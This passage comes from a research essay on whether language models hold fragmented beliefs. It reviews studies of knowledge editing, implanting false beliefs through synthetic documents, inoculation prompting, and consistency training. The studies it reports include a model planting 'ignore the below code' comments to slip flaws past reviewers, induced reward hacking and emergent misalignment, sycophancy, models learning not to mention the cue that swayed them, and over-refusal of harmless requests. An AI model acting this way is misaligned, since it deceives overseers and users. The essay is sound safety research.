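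Their paper covered models that had only been pretrained, and they were unsure whether the view would still hold after fine-tuning. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the view to fine-tuned assistants. They propose that fine-tuning refines one character, the Assistant, and that it makes sense to attribute beliefs to this character even if it is questionable to attribute them to the network. They are unsure how complete this account is, particularly whether the network has any goals apart from the Assistant's.

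After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it also stated that the United States had 38 states. Marks and colleagues explain that the training made a nineteenth-century speaker more likely, and that such a speaker would say both things. Adopting a character can therefore change many related answers consistently, as a change of fragment should also do.

Norby's point about acceptance applies more strongly to role-play. Someone who goes along with talk of a gold tooth accepts one false claim, whereas someone playing a character adopts a whole outlook. From the outside, that outlook looks like a belief fragment, and the main difference is whether the contrary information remains available.

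Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with 15 characters from the past, including Darwin. For each one, they collected false claims that people of the time believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They wrote such a claim into the model's previous reply, then told the model that many experts disagreed and asked if it was sure. They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim, and used a probe to measure whether the model's activations represented the claim as true. They scaled the probe so that an average false statement scored 0 and an average true one scored 1.

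The results for Llama 3.3 70B depended on how it was trained. Some versions were trained only on 300 questions answered in character. Others went through Open Character Training, a longer process that also includes the character's reflections on itself. For comparison, a third kind was trained on bad medical advice, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects (emergent misalignment). Sturgeon and colleagues tested this kind on a different set of false claims, including denials of historical atrocities.

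| Training | Shift towards "true" on the probe | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 (atrocity claims) | 56% | 82% |

The first kind of model gave details such as its character's name and birthplace in 98% of tests. But it usually withdrew the character's false beliefs when challenged, often without dropping the role. This fits acceptance rather than belief, though after Open Character Training a role begins to resemble a belief.

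The challenge test also measures willingness to give way, so the 14% means little on its own. When a claim was true and the character would have believed it, the same models defended it 65% of the time, and the gap between the two figures suggests pretence. The probe is weaker evidence because, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge, it may respond to how plausible or coherent a statement is. They found only a modest correlation (0.21) between a claim's probe score and whether the model defended it.

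### Are there any beliefs to fragment?

Some philosophers would reject the comparison because they think language models have no beliefs. Millière and Buckner describe several versions of this position. In one, attributing beliefs to a text predictor is a category mistake, and in a milder one it is a useful fiction. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that models have internal representations but doubt that these amount to beliefs, partly because the models' outputs are so unstable across prompts.

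Millière and Buckner answer the first version by arguing that it is a fallacy to infer that a model trained to predict text can do nothing else, since the training objective does not fully describe the resulting system and fine-tuning adds other objectives. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further, arguing that people routinely and correctly describe chatbots as answering questions, and that answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions. The game of twenty questions is a problem for this argument, because the chatbot answers "What were you thinking of?" even though it was not thinking of anything.

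Others hold that we should attribute beliefs to a model if doing so best explains what it does. Smolin and Wilder provide evidence of this kind. They inferred a hidden number from a model's decisions, and that number also predicted the probabilities the model stated.

The argument from instability assumes that a believer's answers agree across circumstances. Eric Schwitzgebel's behavioural standard, which *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts in a similar form, also assumes this, since it requires a model to affirm a claim consistently when directly asked. Fragmentationists reject the assumption for people such as Lewis and can reject it for models too. But this supports attributing beliefs to a model only if its answers are stable within each condition, which excludes a model that gives a new date every time.

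Even someone who remains sceptical can use an access table to ask whether a model's information comes in batches, without calling that information belief.

### Working through one pair

The conflicting answers about the bridge would need several follow-up tests, each run perhaps 100 times in separate conversations:

| Follow-up | Result that favours a rival explanation |
|---|---|
| Repeat both original prompts | Both give a similar mixture of years: uncertainty |
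| Ask both times when the bridge first opened to traffic | Both now give 1931: a different reading |
| Have the visitor say that his grandfather came in the 1920s | The guide now gives a date in the 1920s: giving way |
| During the tour, ask for the opening date for an engineer's safety report | The guide gives 1931: a role |
| Replace the question about the date with one about whether the bridge was in use in 1940 | The answers match neither date: no settled belief |

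Conflicting beliefs remain a good explanation if the two prompts reliably give different years, and neither the clearer wording nor the visitor's hints remove the difference. The guide should also give 1947 for the safety report and deny that the bridge was in use in 1940, while the model given the plain prompt should say that it was.

Real results would probably be mixed. Suppose the model answers 1947 in 5 of 100 runs with the plain prompt, in 55 when it is cast as a guide and the visitor does not mention his grandfather, and in 90 when he does. Of the 85-point difference, 35 points come from the visitor's remark and 50 from casting the model as a guide. Only those 50 points could reflect a fragment, and the safety report would help show whether they reflect role-play instead.

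The safety report is the least decisive of the tests, because asking for it also changes the elicitation condition. If the guide answers 1931, it may have had that date available all along, or the request may have activated a different fragment. To help tell these apart, a probe could score the statement that the bridge opened in 1947 while the tour is under way and before anyone mentions an engineer. A low score while the model tells visitors 1947 would suggest that it is playing a role, provided that the probe reliably scores other claims about dates in the same conversation.

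## When a model learns a new fact, does the change reach everything it bears on?

Suppose a developer corrects a model's wrong opening date for a bridge. Does the model also change its answer about whether the bridge was in use in 1940? Bendaña and Mandelbaum's locality thesis, that people normally revise one fragment at a time, implies that a correction should reach some related answers and miss others. Researchers can test this because they can put a chosen fact into a model's weights, either by editing a few weights or by fine-tuning the model on documents that take the fact for granted.

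### Editing a few weights

Weight editing relies on the observation that some layers of a network work roughly like a lookup table that maps a subject, such as Lionel Messi, to facts about him. An editing method changes the weights so that Messi's team becomes Inter Miami instead of Paris Saint-Germain. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, noted that researchers had mostly checked only whether the model repeated the new fact in other wordings and whether unrelated facts stayed the same. But if Messi has moved to Miami, he probably also lives in a different country and plays in a different league. The paper calls these further changes ripple effects.

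They prepared several thousand edits, each with about 20 or more questions about facts within two steps of the edited fact. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. They counted only edits that had worked, and only questions that the model could answer before the edit. The first row of the table gives the lowest score for any model and method. The other rows show how three editing methods scored on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

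| What the model should do after the edit | Score |
|---|---|
| Give the new sibling when the question calls Prince "Prince Roger Nelson" | At least 86.8% |
| Draw logical consequences, such as that Prince is Carminowe's sibling | 26.5–39.1% |
| Give Carminowe's profession when asked for the profession of Prince's sibling | 17.0–37.9% |
| Name Carminowe as a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince | 13.6–39.1% |
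| Still name the same mother for Prince | 34.4–39.1% |

The edited model could state the new fact when Prince was called by another name, but it could rarely use the fact. A sixth test checked that Prince kept his other siblings. Across all six tests, the editing methods averaged between 38% and 66%, depending on the model, and larger models did better.

The last row is also a problem for the locality thesis. In these tests, adding a new sibling for Prince should not change who his mother is, yet GPT-2 lost more than half of such facts. The thesis allows a revision to miss beliefs in other fragments, but not to destroy beliefs it has no bearing on.

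Locality also predicts that a model will give its old answer wherever the edit has not reached. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers from a Llama model that they had edited with a method called ROME. Only 20.5% were the old answer, while in 45% of cases the model declined to answer and in 34.5% it produced something false or irrelevant. These figures understate how often the old answer survived, because the sample included questions where it was still correct and so could not count as a failure, but much of the edit's effect was still damage.

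Logical consequences were especially hard to change for well-known subjects. On another model, GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on logical consequences for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones. Bendaña and Mandelbaum might say that more copies of the old beliefs survive when a subject is famous. Cohen and colleagues suggest only that popular subjects have more related facts to update.

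These methods are now old, and researchers have since built others specifically to spread an edit. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) cites several recent attempts, including *ChainEdit*, which uses chains of logical rules. The broadest test of a newer method is in *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which used AlphaEdit, then among the best available. To implant whole stories, such as a false account of the 2022 Kansas vote on an abortion amendment, the researchers split each story into single-sentence claims and edited them one by one. The edited models often picked up one aspect of a story without the rest, and adding more versions of each claim did not consistently help. A short claim, such as that the amendment passed by 52% to 48%, gave the model too little context to connect it with the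 others, while a longer one attached the new information to the extra words as well as to the subject.

Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than ROME. When Cohen and colleagues began the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact, average scores rose by more than 10 points for GPT-NeoX and by 29 for Llama. The weights were unchanged, so these models could draw many of the right consequences when the fact was in the prompt.

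### Fine-tuning on documents

*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin et al., 2025) describes a method that resembles how a model originally learns. The researchers write a detailed description of a world in which a false claim is true. A language model then generates about 40,000 documents from that world for each claim, such as news articles and textbook passages, and the researchers fine-tune the target model on them. They count a model as believing a claim if its behaviour fits the claim in a wide range of contexts, which is close to the dispositional view of belief.

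Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B and measured the depth of the resulting beliefs in three ways.

The first measure is whether the model uses the claim in distant reasoning. After training a model to hold that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast ovens wear out. Another false claim was that traders unconsciously favour prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. When asked to improve a trading program, the model built in this effect and cited the invented scientist credited with discovering it. The document-trained models generally used their implanted claims in such tasks, whereas the AlphaEdit models mostly did not. The claims also carried over to Spanish, Russian,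 Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English.

The second measure is resistance to challenge. Kansas voters rejected the abortion amendment, with 59% against it. The researchers told a model trained on the false account that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. It still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. Asked to find the error in a text that repeated the false account, it picked out a minor point about a six-week ban and again answered that the amendment had passed. A model that had only received the false account in its prompt abandoned it in both tests. So the advantage that Cohen and colleagues found for prompting is that a new fact carries over to more related answers, not that it better withstands challenge.

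When Slocum and colleagues gave a document-trained version of Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, up to 1,200 tokens to think critically, its implanted beliefs stayed about as strong. Models changed their position partway through their reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The researchers suspect that current training gives models little practice in questioning their own beliefs, and future models may be better at it.

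The third measure is whether the claim looks like real knowledge inside the network. Standard truth probes classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. A harder test used 20 false implanted facts, 20 true implanted facts and 20 ordinary ones, all in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers trained a probe on 59 of the 60 to separate true from false, then applied it to the one left out. The probe classified most of the false claims as false, so the model's activations still distinguished them from real knowledge. This need not mean the model disbelieved them, because the invented documents used more words for surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have detected that difference.

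Results on the last two measures depended heavily on how plausible the claim was:

| Kind of false claim | Example | Under challenge | In the harder probe test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held | All passed as true |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held | Three of five passed as true |
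| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Probe caught them |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often collapsed | Probe caught them |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model often treated these false events as plausible before training. Across all 24 claims, the probability the model gave to the false option before training predicted later success fairly well, accounting for around 60% of the variation on most tests.

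### The law of gravity

Both teams found the same conflict with the inverse cube law. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that stated this false law, and the model then used it to solve physics problems. But when they showed it descriptions of this law and the correct inverse square law and asked which was more likely to be true, it chose the inverse square law. In the study by Slocum and colleagues, Llama also used the false law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

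Wang and colleagues report a similar split in a model instructed to hide security flaws in code. They had implanted the false claim that human reviewers always skip code under a comment such as "ignore the below code". The model sometimes wrote such comments, as if relying on the claim, but almost always rejected the claim when shown it beside the true version. However, the model also wrote the comments when the researchers put the claim in its instructions instead of implanting it. The model's use of the claim may therefore have been closer to acceptance than to belief.

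The gravity results are the best evidence so far for something like two fragments, because the false inverse cube law was part of a detailed story and influenced related answers, including estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. An access table would list the inverse cube law in the row for solving problems and the inverse square law in the row for judging claims.

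Two features of the experiments weaken this reading. First, the prompts that brought back the correct law also gave the model a reason to doubt the false one, either by asking for an error or by describing the alternative. Models are very sensitive to such material. When Slocum and colleagues had a simulated web search return a detailed account that contradicted the implanted claim, belief in the claim fell sharply. But a model with no implanted claim followed a false search result to a similar extent for most kinds of fact. Second, the split was clearest for claims that contradict basic knowledge and faded as claims became more plausible. A weak new association competing with a strong old one would produce this gradient without any boundary between two bodies of belief.

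### What decides how far a claim spreads

Slocum and colleagues held the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different instructions they used to generate them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the same description. More variety made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions about the claim, but it greatly improved the model's use of the claim in reasoning about distantly related questions. How widely a model applies a new fact therefore depends partly on how many kinds of context the fact appeared in during training. This also fits the reversal curse, which persisted when models were trained on paraphrases that all stated the fact in the same order.

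Without precautions, document training also led models to bring up the implanted subject where it did not belong. A model trained on a false story about the approval of a drug for ALS, a disease of the nerves, might mention the drug when someone asked about careers in healthcare policy. The researchers reduced this by mixing in ordinary web pages and starting each invented document with a short tag. The model learned to raise the subject mainly after the tag, but its belief in the claim was about as strong without the tag. So whether a model mentions a claim unprompted is partly separate from whether it relies on that claim.

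Changes in a model's political views also seem to weaken as they spread. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. Their views shifted less on questions further in meaning from the training topics, but the shift still affected a later task that measured gender bias.

### Tying what a model learns to a context

Training can also be designed to confine a claim more sharply to one context. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that repeated a false claim. The system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) stated the claim, said it was false, and told the model to pretend it was true. Afterwards, without that prompt, the model did not believe the claim. Beginning each training document with a notice that it was synthetic and false had much less effect. The model still came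 to believe all but the most obvious falsehoods, even though it could easily tell that the documents were false when asked.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction to pretend led the model to learn the claim as part of something like a role. But the system prompt already contained the claim, so the model could repeat it from there, and the training may have taught it very little. To show that a claim has become tied to a context, researchers would have to remove it from the prompt and find that some other part of the context still leads the model to repeat it.

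*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) has similar evidence, though about behaviour rather than facts. Its experiments trained models on code with security flaws, which can cause emergent misalignment, using a system prompt that described the model as a malicious, evil assistant. The trained models showed no misalignment when they had no system prompt, or one calling for helpfulness and honesty. The misalignment returned easily when the prompt was "You are evil." It also returned with prompts that mentioned writing code, including "You write secure code." An ordinary model would have no reason to misbehave after that instruction, so the training must have linked the misalignment to prompts about code.

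A second 2025 study, which Anthropic summarises under the same main title, found that telling a model to misbehave during training made it behave better afterwards. Good behaviour can also stay tied to its context. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* reports that training directly on a safety test's scenarios can suppress misbehaviour there without carrying over well to other situations.

The results on inoculation resemble fragmentation more closely than any result on facts does. A cue controls whether many kinds of bad behaviour appear together, much as the name of a café activates a fragment on Bendaña and Mandelbaum's account. However, the behaviour sometimes appears without the cue, and what the cue activates looks more like a character than a set of beliefs.

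### Joining facts from separate documents

Language models can sometimes combine information from two training documents without seeing both in the prompt, which they could not do if each document's information were stored in isolation. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports that language models can infer a hidden pattern from information scattered across their training data and then describe it in words. The bakery estimates are a milder case, since the oven temperature came from the invented documents and most of what the model knows about running a bakery came from its original training.

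Information from documents can also change what a model does. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues fine-tuned models on texts that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack, which means satisfying the measure of success instead of doing the task. None of the texts demonstrated reward hacking, but training on them could increase or decrease it. Hu and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

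Models sometimes fail to make a connection that a person might. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of an article explaining how researchers use synthetic documents to implant false beliefs, then used the same technique on that model. Knowing about the technique did not weaken the implanted beliefs. This result is not conclusive, because the article did not say which claims were false, and a model might know that such documents exist without suspecting the ones it was trained on.

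### Fragments or patchy generalisation?

On a fragment account, a change should spread within a batch of related beliefs and stop at its edge. Weight editing does not reliably spread a change within a batch, but it bypasses the way a model ordinarily learns, so its failures are better evidence about editing than about how a model organises what it knows. Document training does spread a change, but for plausible claims these studies found no edge where it stopped. The model used the claim across tasks and languages and defended it when challenged, much as the unified picture would predict.

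Patchy generalisation explains more of the evidence. A new fact reaches further when the training text is varied and the fact is plausible, and less far when it has to replace something the model learned from a lot of other text. After repeating some of Wang and colleagues' experiments, one researcher concluded in *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* that models have "a collection of belief-like behavioral tendencies" and not crisp beliefs. This fits the gravity results better than the Kansas results, where the tendencies were very consistent.

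Studies of how models learn facts therefore give the locality thesis little support. The thesis could still be right about information that a model learned in separate contexts from the start, such as the conventions of two professions. The document experiments didn't test this case, because they trained a single claim into as many contexts as possible. None of these studies implanted one connected story in one kind of context and a conflicting story in another, and then corrected a single detail of the first.

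## Can training for consistency unify a model's beliefs?

Document training teaches a model one new claim and leaves it to infer the consequences. Consistency training starts from the model's own answers and adjusts its weights so that it responds the same way to inputs whose differences should not matter. If this worked perfectly, every row of the model's access table would hold the same information, as the unified picture assumes. But a method can raise a consistency score without coming close to that. The model may learn only to ignore changes of wording, or to give consistent verdicts on the kinds of question it was trained on, while its answers to other questions still rely on conflicting information.

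### The first methods

After measuring the consistency of BERT and similar models, Elazar and colleagues tried to improve it by training the models further with a penalty for giving different predictions to two wordings of the same fact. The penalty covered only a set of candidate answers, so most of the vocabulary stayed as it was. They also kept training the models to fill in missing words, using either Wikipedia or the prompt patterns.

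The ordinary training is there for a reason, because agreement alone is easy to achieve. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports what happened when the only objective was to answer paraphrased questions about medical images alike. The model learned to say Yes to every question, whatever the image showed, and its accuracy fell to chance. The study replaced this objective with

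L = L_consistency + λ · L_accuracy.

The first term measures how far the probabilities of Yes and No differ between a question and its paraphrase. The second term rises when the model gives the wrong answer. This keeps the model from always answering Yes, but it requires someone to supply the right answers. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model to be more consistent without needing correct answers. They had the model produce answers and then judge them, and trained it on the cases in which the two agreed. Consistency improved across six tasks, and the model also got better at producing answers, judging them, or both. The training brought the model's responses to these two kinds of question closer together within the tasks it trained on. A wrong sum would still be included in the training data if the model judged it correct.

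*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024) set a more ambitious goal. It calls a model coherent if the statements to which it gives high probability are compatible, and complete if it also gives high probability to whatever they imply. A model that met both conditions would fit the unified picture, including logical omniscience. The method starts from seed documents, which can be trusted facts, new information from a user, or the model's own text. The model then generates text that each seed implies or contradicts, for use in further training. From the seed "Country music originated in the United Kingdom", it generates the statement that the UK is famous for country music, as well as a question about where country music originated. This objective covers questions that never mention the original fact, unlike a penalty on inconsistent answers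 to paraphrases. However, the seed in this example and its consequences are false, so the method depends on the model giving some contradicting text a higher probability than the seed.

Ordinary training has since made some of this work less necessary. *Beyond Compression* (2026) gave models three paraphrases of each maths problem and 16 attempts at each, and counted the problems for which every paraphrase got at least one correct answer. For Qwen3-4B, the share rose from 26% after pretraining to 58% after fine-tuning on examples and 84% at the end of training, without any penalty for inconsistency. But DSMath-7B rose only from 5% to 21% with fine-tuning, and a final stage of reinforcement learning (training by reward) left it at 20%. One correct answer in 16 is also a lenient standard. Some researchers who still train on paraphrases now aim for correct answers instead of agreement. *Hallucination-R1*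 (2026) fine-tunes Qwen3-8B to answer especially difficult rewordings correctly, and counts a question as robustly answered only if the model gets every rewording right.

### Answering a loaded prompt like a plain one

Current consistency training mostly deals with prompts that contain something that should make no difference, such as the user's guess at the answer. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) compared two methods using pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair was plain, and the other wrapped the same request in a cue, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" or a story meant to get round the model's refusals (a jailbreak).

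To match outputs, the researchers recorded the model's reply to the plain prompt and then fine-tuned the model to give that reply to the wrapped one. This method, bias-augmented consistency training, comes from earlier work by James Chua and others. To match activations, they ran the original model on the plain prompt, recorded its activations, and trained the model to reproduce them on the wrapped prompt. The loss is

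the average over layers and tokens of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(plain)‖²,

where h₀ is the activation in the original model, which stays fixed. The average covers only the stretch of text with which both prompts end, because training on every token made the model behave erratically.

An earlier experiment suggested that matching activations could work. Copying the plain prompt's activations into Gemma 2 2B as it read the wrapped version raised the rate at which the model avoided the user's wrong answer from 49% to 86%. Copying them at only one layer raised it to 65%.

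The training questions came from three sets of multiple-choice and reasoning problems, and the test questions came from MMLU, a separate exam-style benchmark. On two Gemma models with 27 billion parameters, both methods raised the rate of avoiding the user's wrong answer by about 10 to 12 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash started out better and gained less:

| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Before training | Matching outputs | Matching activations |
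|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the wrong answer that the user suggests | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Answers plain MMLU questions correctly | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |
| Complies with harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Answers harmless requests that look harmful | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

The jailbreak tests included both familiar and new jailbreaks, so they partly measure transfer. The table also shows that matching outputs stopped far more harmful replies but led to many refusals of harmless requests.

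Irpan and colleagues then tested whether the two methods were equivalent. As Gemma 3 4B learned to match its outputs, its activations on the two prompts moved further apart. When it learned to match its activations, the loss on its outputs hardly fell. Both versions got better at resisting the user's suggestions. A model can therefore learn to give similar answers to two prompts while processing them less similarly than before, so agreement between its answers is poor evidence that they now draw on the same stored information. The tests also leave out most of the conflicts that fragmentation is supposed to explain, so a model could pass them all and still contradict itself about the Ajay River and the Salar de Arizaro.

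### Learning not to mention the cue

Training a model to resist one kind of cue does not always protect it against other kinds. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) trained two open models on a single cue, in which the user claims to have read a plausible argument for a wrong option. It then tested them on much harder questions with that cue and five new ones. Matching outputs reduced the influence of the trained cue on both models. It reduced the average influence of the new cues on Llama 3.1 8B but not on GPT OSS 20B. GPT OSS became more likely to follow one new cue, which puts a wrong answer into the model's own previous reply and asks it to explain its reasoning.

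Imran and colleagues also counted how often the models' replies mentioned a cue that had switched the answer. After output matching, both models mentioned it much less often, for the trained cue and on average for the new ones. Output matching trains the model to give the wrapped prompt the same reply it gives the plain prompt. That reply cannot mention a cue that isn't there, so the training penalises every mention. The model learned to reply as if the cue had not affected it, even when the cue had decided its answer. This is the clearest evidence that agreement between a model's replies can be a learned way of responding rather than a sign of unified belief.

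Their remedy is to match only the rate of the behaviour that matters. Suppose a model picks the user's option in 40% of replies to the wrapped prompt and in 5% of replies to the plain one. Each reply to the wrapped prompt earns a reward of

r = −(p − p_ref)(T − p),

where p is 0.40, p_ref is 0.05, and T is 1 if the reply picks the user's option and 0 if it does not. A reply that follows the cue earns −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and one that resists it earns −0.35 × (−0.40) = 0.14. Nothing in the reward depends on what the model says about the cue.

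This method did as well as output matching on the new cues for Llama and better for GPT OSS. It largely kept the models' tendency to mention what had swayed them, although GPT OSS mentioned the trained cue less often. Rate matching needed only 64 training questions, compared with about 2,000 for output matching, but it required 128 replies to each version of every question. Both models were small and got fewer than a quarter of the test questions right, so some of the switches between answers must have been due to chance.

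### Letting the answers settle

A model's answers can also drift when the only new text it sees is its own earlier answers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, asked models to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one text, so that each answer could depend on the previous ones. A coherent believer learns nothing from its own repeated guesses, so if it gives option B a probability of 0.6 now, the probabilities it might give B ten answers later should also average 0.6. Llama 3.1 8B failed this test for about the first five answers, after which its average probabilities stabilised.

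Kim and colleagues trained the models to give their eventual answers from the start. From a given point, they simulated several continuations and averaged the model's probabilities at an earlier step and at a later one, up to six steps ahead. The loss was the cross-entropy between the two averages, which is smallest when the earlier average matches the later. They held the later average fixed during the update, so the early answers moved towards the later ones.

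The training questions came from one benchmark, CommonsenseQA, but drift also fell sharply on two others, so the effect carried over to new questions of the same form. Accuracy barely changed. Llama scored 78.0%, 80.5% and 61.2% on the three benchmarks when asked directly, and 77.0%, 80.5% and 62.2% after training, with five of its own sampled answers in the prompt. Compared with direct questioning, its confidence matched its accuracy better on all three benchmarks with five sampled answers in the prompt, but worse on two of them with only one. The method unifies a model's successive answers to one question, but according to the paper it stabilises beliefs "regardless of their factual correctness".

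### Searching for the most coherent labels

The method closest to merging fragments works on many claims at once. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, gave a pretrained model a set of unlabelled claims and searched for the set of True and False labels that best fitted together by the model's own lights. The score of a set of labels is

U = α · Σ log P(label of claim i | all the other claims and labels) − number of contradictions.

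The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the others, and α sets how much that counts. The search starts with eight claims labelled at random. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the label that the model finds most probable given the other labels, and repairs any contradiction this creates. It keeps the change if the score improves. It also keeps some changes that lower the score, so that it can recover from early mistakes, but it does this less often as the search goes on.

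Their small example has four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. There are 16 ways to label them true or false, but only four if exactly one claim in each pair must be true. Two of those four mix standards, for example by favouring both honesty and cheating, so their labels predict one another badly. The other two are both perfectly coherent, since one favours honesty and correct code and the other favours lying and cheating. Coherence alone doesn't distinguish these two, and the search picks the first because the pretrained model already assigns it a higher probability.

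A Llama model fine-tuned on its own labels nearly matched one trained on the answer key. It judged maths solutions with 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1%, and common misconceptions with 90.9%, compared with 92.0%. In judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless, the method scored 68.0%, while training on people's labels scored 65.5%. The test items were new but of the same kind as the training items, so these results show agreement only within a type of question.

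*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the most coherent labels to be true when the pretrained model is already a good approximation to the process that generates the data. When it isn't, or when another distinction is more salient to the model, training for coherence finds labels that follow something else. Wen and colleagues showed this with a made-up preference for poems that mention the sun, on which the method did no better than guessing. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) found a more worrying case. When used to label political claims as factually correct or incorrect, nearly all such methods produced labels that tracked the claims' political leaning more closely than their truth.

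Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) had already proved, in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, that arbitrary features could satisfy the consistency conditions that a leading method used to find knowledge inside a network. They expected later methods to have the same trouble, for instance in distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

### When the majority is wrong

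All these methods can train a model to give a false answer consistently. Suppose a bridge opened in 1931, and a researcher asks a model for the year in five wordings. It answers 1931 twice and 1947 three times. When asked whether the bridge was in use in 1940, it answers yes in every wording. The researcher takes the majority answer, 1947, as the label and trains the model until it gives that answer in all five wordings. This answer is false and contradicts the model's answer about 1940, which the training did not change.

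| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct dates | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Pairs of wordings that agree on the date | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Wordings in which the date fits the answer about 1940 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Training raised the consistency score from 40% to 100%, but the model now always gives the wrong date, and its beliefs about the bridge fit together worse than before. Before training, some wordings of the question would have produced the true date. Egan argued that dividing beliefs into fragments can limit the damage a false belief does in people, and here the training removed that protection.

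Collecting more answers would make the majority more likely to be wrong. If each answer is 1947, the wrong date, with probability 0.6 and 1931 otherwise, the majority is wrong 68% of the time with five answers, 85% with 25 and 98% with 101. A method that scored the date together with the answer about 1940 might choose 1931, because 1947 contradicts what the model always says about 1940. But if the model also believed that a ferry served the crossing until 1945, the most consistent set of answers could still include the wrong date.

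*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning can turn this into a loop. The majority answer becomes the label, training rewards replies that match it, and the next vote is more lopsided. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows an extreme case, in which Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on its own majority answers to problems from a 2025 maths competition. Almost all the labels were wrong from the start. During training, the share of the model's replies that gave the most common answer rose towards 100%, while its accuracy fell to zero.

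Training for consistency can also make a model worse on new material. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) trained a chart-reading model on the majority of its own eight answers about five types of chart. On two types outside the training set, the model became less accurate but agreed with itself more confidently.

Wrong majorities may do little harm on balance. As a check, *Learning from Consensus and Disagreement* (2026) used the true answers to remove every problem on which the majority was wrong. This changed final average accuracy on competition maths from 53.70% to 53.90% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 35.28% to 35.17% for a smaller one. So the damage depends on how often the model's most common answer is right to begin with. Training can also include safeguards, such as dropping uncertain labels or intervening when the correct answer is about to vanish from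 the votes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, concludes that these reduce the problem, but that the reward still depends on the model's own answers. Checking the votes with an external tool avoids that dependence where such a tool exists, as it does for arithmetic.

More capable models may still be consistently wrong. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared models with reasoning mode on and off, keeping their weights fixed. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. Agreement between a model's answers is therefore weaker evidence that they are right when reasoning is on.

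### Consistent misbehaviour

The same thing can happen to conduct. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, first fine-tuned seven open models to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied seven kinds of consistency training, in 602 runs altogether. The two methods from the DeepMind comparison had large effects in both directions:

| Misbehaviour | Matching outputs | Matching activations |
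|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

The increase in the last row seems to contradict the DeepMind result. Africa and Mani explain that the DeepMind models behaved well on the plain prompts, so the training spread good behaviour to the wrapped ones. Their own models often gave flattering replies even to the plain prompts, and the training spread those instead. They suggest that reward hacking decreased because the attempts varied widely, whereas the flattering replies all followed much the same template of approval and praise, and behaviour that is already uniform survives training for consistency. They had induced all the misbehaviour artificially. In Llama models already trained on human feedback, the average increase in flattery was close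 to zero.

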